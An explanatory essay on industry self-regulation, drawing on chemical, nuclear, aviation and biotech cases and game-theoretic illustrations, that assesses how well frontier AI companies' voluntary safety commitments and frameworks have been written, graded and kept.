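# Industry self-regulation and frontier AI safety commitments

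## Why would rival companies regulate themselves, and what makes it hold?

In industry self-regulation, the firms in an industry set rules for their own conduct and, to some degree, enforce them. Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators and securities dealers have all done this. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have made similar promises about safety. Many of these promises appear in safety frameworks, the published policies on how each company will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models.

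Self-regulation falls between a single firm's pledge, which binds no other firm, and public law, which binds every firm whether it agrees or not. Definitions vary in breadth. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, applied the term to everything from private arrangements with no legal rules behind them to delegated rules that the state enforces. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, defined it more narrowly as supplying a public good beyond what the law requires, and called it industry self-regulation when firms act together to improve the whole industry's reputation.

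Rival companies have a reason to avoid self-regulation, because a firm that pays for precautions its competitors skip has higher costs. Lenox expected that the market would drive out such a firm, or its shareholders would replace its managers, unless the precautions also brought some financial benefit. The usual explanations for self-regulation therefore start from self-interest.

### A shared reputation and the threat of law

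A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody can easily fence off, such as a fishery or an aquifer. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King extended the idea to reputation. Outsiders can rarely see how careful a particular plant is, so they judge it partly by what happens at plants like it. Firms share a reputation commons when one firm's conduct changes how observers judge the rest, so an accident at one harms them all.

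Sometimes the harm is a penalty shared by the whole industry. The US government could not establish which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, so it charged every chemical producer a fee toward the cleanup. Sometimes the harm comes from investors. Barnett and King cited earlier research on car recalls, in which General Motors lost more market value after a Ford or Chrysler recall than the recalling company did. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American reactor owners set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

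Barnett and King measured how accidents at chemical firms affected the share prices of other firms in the industry. They took 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone. For 735 firms with chemical operations, they compared share prices over the following five days with what general market movements would have predicted. Before December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent after Bhopal, then became negligible once the industry had started Responsible Care, its own safety program. Fading memories of Bhopal did not account for the drop, since the time since the disaster had no significant effect when Barnett and King added it to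 their model. They declined to say that losses this small had driven firms to organize, and thought that fear of a much larger accident had played a part.

Earlier research had found no sign that members of the program cut pollution faster than other firms. Barnett and King suggested that outreach, such as plant tours and quick information after an accident, had calmed outsiders instead, though they did not measure the outreach. Firms that share a reputation have a reason to pay for whatever reassures the public, and making plants safer is often an expensive way to do that.

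The threat of regulation also affects an industry as a group. Legislators may leave an industry alone if they believe it can police itself, and any statute they do pass tends to burden careful and careless firms alike. Lenox reported a theoretical result by the economists Segerson and Dawson that some firms will keep a voluntary program going, even while others contribute nothing, as long as membership costs them less than the regulation they expect if the program collapses. He also explained that firms have to act together because outsiders cannot tell good performers from bad. Otherwise, a careful firm could get higher prices or face fewer protests by acting alone.

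### Clubs and how they fail

Both motives leave room for free-riding, which *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005) described as one firm benefiting from another's actions without sharing the cost. If the industry improves its reputation or avoids a new law, every firm benefits, including those that did nothing to help.

Club theory offers a way to narrow the gap. A club good is one whose owner can keep people out, but which one person can use without leaving less for others, such as an uncrowded golf course. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) analyzes voluntary environmental programs in these terms. Members must meet the program's standards, which benefits the public. In return, only they may use the program's name, and customers, lenders and regulators who value good conduct can reward them for it. The name can be worth more than a company's own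 announcement because outsiders cannot easily check what a lone firm does. A lone firm can also drop its promise whenever it likes, while a club's rules are harder to change.

Much then depends on the club's design. Potoski and Prakash distinguished a club's standards from its "swords", meaning outside audits, disclosure and sanctions. Strict standards make the club's name mean more, but they put off firms that cannot earn back the expense. Adding members makes the name better known, but if too many firms join, membership no longer identifies any of them as a leader. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, examined the same tension between recruiting members and upholding standards in programs run by the US Environmental Protection Agency.

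Firms can free-ride on a self-regulation program whether or not they join it. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski separated a firm's decision to join from its later decision to keep the rules or shirk them, which depends on monitoring and enforcement. Adverse selection is a separate problem, in which a program attracts the worst performers because they gain most from its good name. Lenox reported this pattern in Responsible Care.

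### An illustration with ten firms

In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, each firm can take a precaution that costs it 6 and saves every firm, including itself, 1. A firm that acts alone spends 6 and saves 1, a loss of 5. If all ten act, each spends 6 and saves 10, a gain of 4. But a firm would gain 9 if the other nine acted and it didn't, so without some further inducement no firm acts.

Now give members of a club a benefit B, the value of its good name. Let p be the chance that the club catches a member who shirks, and F the fine it then imposes on top of taking away B. Shirking saves a member 5 and exposes it to an expected loss of p(B + F). Complying pays only if

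p(B + F) ≥ 5.

If B = 8 and p = 0.25, B + F must be at least 20, so the fine F must be at least 12. Without checks, p is 0, so the left side is 0 however large the fine is, and a company always does better by shirking.

Adverse selection arises once the firms differ. Suppose one of them runs an old plant, where the same precaution costs 12. The table shows how much a firm gains by joining rather than staying outside, if the other firms' behavior doesn't change.

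| Checks and penalty | Ordinary firm joins and complies | Old-plant firm joins and complies | Either firm joins and shirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 3 | −3 | 8 |
| p = 0.25, expulsion only | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| p = 0.25, expulsion and F = 12 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| p = 0.25, expulsion and F = 24 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

A fine of 12 is just enough to make the ordinary firm comply, but the firm with the old plant still gains 3 by joining and shirking. That firm stays out only if the fine is above 24. If the club can only expel members, it has to catch shirkers at least five times in eight before even ordinary members comply.

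Real clubs are often in that last position because antitrust law, as Lenox pointed out, limits the penalties that competitors may jointly impose, and a member can escape punishment by leaving. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* puts direct sanctions first among the conditions for success, followed by impartial checks on compliance. It adds that effective programs use outside pressure to discipline their members, either from nongovernmental organizations or from the threat of government regulation.

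Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. A pledge with p = 0 is cheap talk. Careful and careless firms can both sign it, so signing doesn't distinguish them, and once outsiders realize this, B should shrink toward zero. A credible commitment is a promise that would leave its maker worse off if broken, which in the illustration means that p(B + F) reaches 5. According to Barnett and King, membership is a believable signal only if joining leaves poor performers worse off and good performers better off. Someone credible, usually a third-party auditor, must also check compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms.

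Sponsors also have a commitment problem. Potoski and Prakash noted that sponsors with a reputation for strictness can weaken their standards while the reputation lasts, and outsiders may suspect trade associations in particular of doing this. Sponsors can also tighten the standards after members have spent money to join, and firms that foresee this may stay away. Some clubs still do well. Prakash and Potoski found that members of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, on average pollute less and comply better with government regulations.

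### What the state can add

An industry that cannot raise p or F by itself may be able to do so with government backing. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed that regulators match their severity to firms' conduct. At the base of their enforcement pyramid, where most cases end, the regulator relies on persuasion. A firm that does not respond faces a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of its license, and finally permanent loss of it. A second pyramid, for whole industries, rises from self-regulation through enforced self-regulation to detailed government rules, where punishment is discretionary at first and automatic at the top.

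Intermediate penalties matter as much as the most severe one. A regulator that can only punish a firm by closing it down can seldom do so, for political and moral reasons, and firms know this. Graded penalties make the threat of punishment believable at every level. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on research covering 96 Australian agencies, which found a group that had enormous powers, such as revoking broadcasting licenses, but hardly ever used them. The data could not show how well those agencies achieved their goals, so the finding is consistent with the theory but does not test it.

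The main objection is capture, in which a regulator that deals with the same firms year after year, and forgives those that mend their ways, may end up serving them. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that policies that foster cooperation also risk capture and corruption, and they proposed giving citizens' groups, such as unions and environmental organizations, a seat and real power in the process. They also accepted that persuasion fails with a firm that cares only about profit if the regulator and firm meet only once.

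*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982), which introduced the idea, argued that companies are often better able than governments to police corporate conduct, but not necessarily more willing. At one Australian pharmaceutical plant Braithwaite visited, about three inspectors from the American parent company came unannounced twice a year and stayed more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. The gap was also wide in finance, where the securities dealers' association inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968 and the federal regulator surveyed 5.5 percent of non-member dealers in 1969.

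Under Braithwaite's model, each company writes rules to suit its own circumstances. A public agency hears from interested outsiders, then approves the rules or sends them back. Breaking approved rules is an offense. The company's own compliance group does most of the inspecting. Its director must tell the agency whenever management overrules the group, and failing to do so is a crime. Recent laws that hold AI companies to their own safety frameworks borrow part of this design.

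Readers of early drafts mainly doubted that a compliance group on the company's payroll could be independent. Ayres and Braithwaite agreed that nothing could guarantee independence, but thought companies could make interference risky. In some American drug companies, only the chief executive could overrule the quality control director, and only in writing, which would be a foolish personal risk to take for one batch of product. Braithwaite had also seen compliance groups win internal disputes in the pharmaceutical, coal and nursing home industries. Ayres and Braithwaite admitted they had no satisfactory answer to the worry that companies would write loopholes into their own rules, and said only that complicated public rules are probably just as easy to evade.

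In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) applied that term to rules that direct firms to plan toward public goals but let them choose the means. For a food plant, a technology-based rule might specify which equipment to install, and a performance-based rule might limit contamination. A management-based rule would require the plant to identify its own hazards and to write and follow a plan for controlling them.

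Management-based regulation is difficult because nobody can say exactly what good management consists of, so a firm may produce an impressive plan and change little. Coglianese and Lazer accepted this ambiguity. They concluded from cases in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection that the method can work, although regulators have to intervene at several stages of production, which involves the public and private sectors with each other far more than other kinds of regulation do. Coglianese and Nash were less optimistic in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They expected some good results, but none large or reliable enough to make such strategies the main means of environmental protection.

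Meta-regulation, or the regulation of self-regulation, means any deliberate effort to induce firms to create internal rules. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, noted that some writers use the term interchangeably with management-based regulation. He was reviewing a book by Fiona Simon, who had criticized meta-regulation based on a long case study of Australian electricity regulation. Coglianese replied that the regulators she studied had been passive, defensive and weak, and that she had documented abdication. The distinction is fair, but it needs a test that people can apply in advance. If observers call a scheme meta-regulation when it succeeds and abdication when it fails, no evidence can count against the theory. They could, for example, check beforehand whether the regulator has the staff and access to discover that a firm's plan is failing, and a penalty it can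 use when that happens.

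## How well has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation program, is unusually easy to test. Chemical plants above a certain size must report their toxic releases to the government whether or not their owners belong to the program, so researchers can compare members with nonmembers. Nuclear power has a stricter system and a better reputation, but every American utility with a reactor belongs to it, so there are no nonmembers for comparison.

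### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after the gas leak at Bhopal, and made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. It also reports that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between individual companies and the industry as a whole.

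The program's six codes listed more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety, distribution and relations with neighbors. They prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Outside checks came late. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and at first, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a hired consultant saw how individual companies were doing. From 1994, members could volunteer for a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders. The team checked whether a company had a plan for transport accidents, for example, but not whether the plan worked. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000. The association set no deadline for carrying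 out the codes until 1996. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association never expelled a company for falling behind, although some reportedly resigned under pressure.

In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, phoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered all nine questions.

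King and Lenox compared members with nonmembers using government data on 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They totaled each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility on how far its total differed from the estimated norm for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join, a case of adverse selection. Once in the program, members improved more slowly than nonmembers.

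The second finding is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left the program during the period, so it is weak evidence either way. They were cautious about saying the program had done harm, and more confident that it had not helped. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry over the decade, so King and Lenox tested only whether members did better than other firms.

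All such comparisons are subject to self-selection because companies chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explained in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the resulting error can go in either direction. A simple comparison makes the program look worse than it is if companies join because they are struggling to cut pollution, and better if they were going to cut it anyway. In a draft of their study, they found signs that the struggling companies outnumbered the others, so King and Lenox's first estimate may be too harsh.

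To correct for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used conditions at a company's other plants, which could push the company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant they were measuring. For example, if pressure in New Jersey gives Dow Chemical a reason to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. The method assumes that companies don't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. Their published results, which cover 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, were worse for the program than King and Lenox's. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the program, at a time when the average plant was cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year.

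King and Lenox had suggested how a safety program could have this effect. A company accused of carelessness can point to its membership, and if that reduces the pressure on the company, it may make less effort.

The same two economists found a much more favorable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. Their presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, defines an accident as one that killed a worker or put at least three in the hospital. In the raw data, members had more accidents than nonmembers, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. After the correction for self-selection, membership appeared to prevent 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69 percent.

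That large difference depends heavily on the correction. The corrected estimate implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the program, almost four times the nonmembers' actual rate. The presentation counted only 304 accidents, and the estimated effect passed only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with nonmembers' plants that had similar recorded characteristics, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Matching can only adjust for differences that appear in the data, so if members' plants were more dangerous in ways the data missed, 0.66 is too low.

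Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offered a plausible reason why a program might reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents cost a company money in liability and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them just by paying more attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention, since chief executives had to sign annual reports and faced their peers at regional meetings. Cutting toxic releases usually takes new equipment, and because the law didn't regulate several of the chemicals, a company often gained nothing from the cuts.

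Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that Responsible Care's vice president, Terry Yosie, responded to Lenox's research by pointing to recent reforms. The association approved compulsory third-party verification in 2002. Starting in 2005, members had to obtain certificates from independent auditors and renew them every three years.

Neither of the main studies of this change found a benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Self-selection is less of a problem here because the rule applied to all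 members at once, so researchers could compare how members and nonmembers changed afterward. It could still distort the results if the rule affected who joined or left, but the results held when both teams adjusted for that.

These findings don't rule out a small benefit. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues suggested that members had already made the safety improvements that were in their own interest. Still, the findings give reason to doubt that audits alone can fix a weak program. An auditor can confirm that a company has the required procedures without learning whether they reduce pollution.

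The National Association of Chemical Distributors went further than the manufacturers had. According to Nash, it made outside audits compulsory and expelled nine companies that refused an on-site visit. The distributors had a commercial reason to accept this. Manufacturers were already inspecting them under Responsible Care and could take their business elsewhere, and one common audit was less trouble than a separate one for each supplier. Nash suggested that codes may work best when large companies impose them on their trading partners, but called for studies to test whether the distributors' stronger system produced better results.

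### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends inspection teams that include experienced staff on loan from other utilities. In 2011, the teams were visiting 66 sites with 104 reactors every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO scores each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and shows the scores to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

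Utilities risk more than embarrassment if they perform badly. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explained that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, and that INPO's inspections affect the premium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) serves as a public backstop and can revoke a plant's license. King and Lenox noted that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Trout reported that INPO once forced out a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the NRC. In terms of the ten-firm illustration, INPO's inspections raise p, the chance of catching a firm that shirks, while the insurer and the regulator raise F, the penalty.

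Shared financial risk had not been enough to make nuclear reactor operators police each other. Trout pointed out that federal law had required all operators since 1975 to contribute money after a major accident at any one of them, yet they created no effective body to oversee each other until after the Three Mile Island accident.

Performance has improved since then. American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 91 percent in 2010, according to the US Energy Information Administration. No American plant has had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that MIT researchers had modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

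It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observed that when almost every firm in an industry adopts a program at the same time, researchers struggle to identify its effects. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Much of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when several states were opening their electricity markets to competition and idle reactors were becoming more expensive for their owners. The best evidence for INPO is therefore how it operates and what people who have watched it closely think of it. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

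Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. If INPO's authority comes partly from the NRC, fewer inspections could weaken the self-regulation that those plans rely on. Another difficulty is getting new companies to join. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said new companies tend to see INPO as more red tape because they have not yet seen it make plants more reliable.

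### Aircraft, synthetic DNA and a scientists' moratorium

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting companies check their own work on the government's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. The 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. In response to the crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that gave the FAA a say in which employees approve designs for it and penalized managers who interfere with them. Braithwaite's early readers had worried about compliance staff on the company's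 payroll, and this case supports their concern. It also shows that a regulator can delegate so much that it no longer understands the work well enough to know what questions to ask.

Self-regulation has a different weakness among companies that make DNA to order, because a dangerous customer needs only one careless supplier. In 2009, several of these companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen customers and the sequences they order. A company outside the consortium avoids that expense and can accept orders that members refuse. For years the US government only recommended screening. In 2024 the White House told research agencies to make their grantees buy from companies that screen, but the rule did not cover privately funded orders. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed in December 2025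 to make screening compulsory in the European Union.

Scientists have sometimes paused their own research before any accident happened. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that grew stricter with the risk. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants. The moratorium was a short delay for a fairly small group, most of whom had no product to sell, and a public funder soon enforced the precautions that replaced it.

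Efforts at self-governance to reduce technology risk are rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* says this is mostly because few powerful technologies have both peaceful and harmful uses, and governments developed many of those themselves.

### Would the nuclear model suit AI companies?

Researchers who study AI governance have begun to borrow from nuclear safety regulation, liability law and incident reporting, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argued for learning from industry's own efforts as well. They drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, where they judged industry consortia to have been key to improving safety. In their view, voluntary initiatives can apply AI companies' expertise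 and resources to new risks without overburdening the companies. Their advice is for both national regulators and consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

The expertise argument is strong, since AI companies know more about their models than any government does. INPO's history supports it, as Nieh's remark suggests. But INPO's members faced unusually little competition. Most utilities of the time sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a less careful one. King and Lenox, drawing on the work of INPO's historian Joseph Rees, attributed INPO's success partly to this weak competition, the small number of companies, and the regulator in the background.

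Only a few companies build frontier AI, but they sell similar products to the same customers and race to release them. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that a company that invests more in safety will probably release its models later, lose customers and perhaps lose the investors who pay for its next model. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, saw in the Frontier Model Forum the possible beginnings of a body like INPO, the US nuclear power industry's self-regulator, but thought it had "a very long way to go."

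Trout also described a problem that arises even when developers mean well, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If each developer decides alone whether a model is safe to release, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and the chance of a disastrous misjudgment grows with the number of developers. Sharing information would help with this even among companies that don't need policing.

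The new reactor companies offer a small test of the objection about competition. They resemble AI developers more than the old utilities do, since many are startups with investors to satisfy, and most of those in the federal pilot program have not joined INPO's program. Chemical distributors also competed with each other, but they accepted compulsory audits because their suppliers insisted on inspections and losing a supplier would have cost more than passing an audit. An AI company's customers have less reason to insist on precautions against a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

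## What have frontier AI companies promised, and have they kept their word?

AI companies were making joint promises years before frontier AI became a political issue. In 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit in which companies, universities and campaign groups work out good practices. It publishes guidance but cannot make members follow it. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change corporate members' attitudes.

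### The 2023 White House commitments

The promises became more specific after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In July 2023, seven companies agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run it. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on what their models can do, research harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies said they would keep these promises until laws covered the same issues, but they faced no penalty for breaking them.

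Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Companies did best on labeling AI-generated content, partly because those that made no images or sound got those points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them.

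If the researchers found no adequate public evidence for an indicator, they gave the company no credit, even though it might have kept the promise in private. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Wang and colleagues defended the rule by arguing that the companies had made their promises in public and could raise their scores by publishing more. The rule is harshest for security commitments, because publishing details of a company's defenses could help thieves and because some of the eleven companies built few models of their own. But each indicator for model weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

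Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership may not be the cause, because all six members had also signed in the first round, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments were a closer fit with early signatories' existing business practices. They also gave credit for one indicator, sharing information on risks through a forum, largely because of membership, but that accounts for only about 3 points of the 34-point gap. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 37 percent, but it is a poor comparison because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

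Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the results cannot show how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior. The wording also left a lot to interpretation, and two of the researchers who scored every item separately disagreed on about a quarter of them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

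### Seoul and the safety frameworks

Before it hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas. Several did, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One area was how a company would manage the growing risks of more capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea of policies for managing these risks earlier that year, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.

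At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set the thresholds at which the company would consider risks intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all," as the UK government put it. The companies also agreed to give internal governance enough resources and to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

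This promise is much stronger than any in the White House list, but each company chooses its own thresholds and may never have to stop if it sets them high enough.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in July 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

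### How a framework works

Under most frameworks, a company must have certain safeguards if a model gains a certain dangerous capability. For example, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to filter out dangerous requests and answers, continually try to break those filters, and protect the models' weights from theft. Trusted users can get exemptions from the filters.

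Other capabilities are much harder to recognize, such as the ability to speed up AI research itself. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

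In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In a safety report published a day earlier, it had said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerned a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The episode still shows how much a conditional rule depends on the company's own judgment of whether the condition is met. Anthropic had already revised the threshold in April and July, and conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize."

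Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to keep and search records of all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, and have an outside expert review its published risk assessment. It recommends that the industry as a whole do more, including making a strong argument that even a malicious employee with full access could not do much to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic does not promise to meet those recommendations on its own.

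### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

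The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, accepted that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The 54 percent figure is therefore more informative than the comparison with nuclear power, because it counts only practices that some AI company has already put in writing. The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied every peer's best practice would have scored 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most companies also left themselves discretion over major decisions, using phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development.

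These grades cover only written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The Future of Life Institute's index is meant to cover conduct as well. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, which included test results, lawsuits and the treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ on its plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

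The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it relied mostly on public information and could not verify what companies told it. Companies also get credit in the index for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized, so the grades partly reflect agreement with the institute's views. The index's ranking still broadly matches that of Stelling and colleagues, who also put Anthropic first.

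### Broken and weakened promises

Some of the clearest lapses involve the safety reports that companies had promised the White House they would publish for significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the earlier release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report in August. The company had also missed its own May deadline for finishing its safety framework.

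The companies faced few consequences for this. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. xAI's grade in the Future of Life Institute's index fell from D to F between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, for many reasons besides late reports. xAI still joined five other companies in signing a new White House agreement on audits and internal controls in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

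Other companies avoided breaking their promises by revising them. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitment to pause, and that Meta had retreated from its own.

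Clauses like OpenAI's address a real problem. In the ten-firm illustration, a firm that takes precautions alone loses money, and the clause lets it relax them. But if every company may drop to the level of its least careful rival, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them, as Stelling and colleagues warned. The direct consequences for OpenAI were criticism from reviewers and, perhaps, part of a fall in its overall grade from C+ to C.

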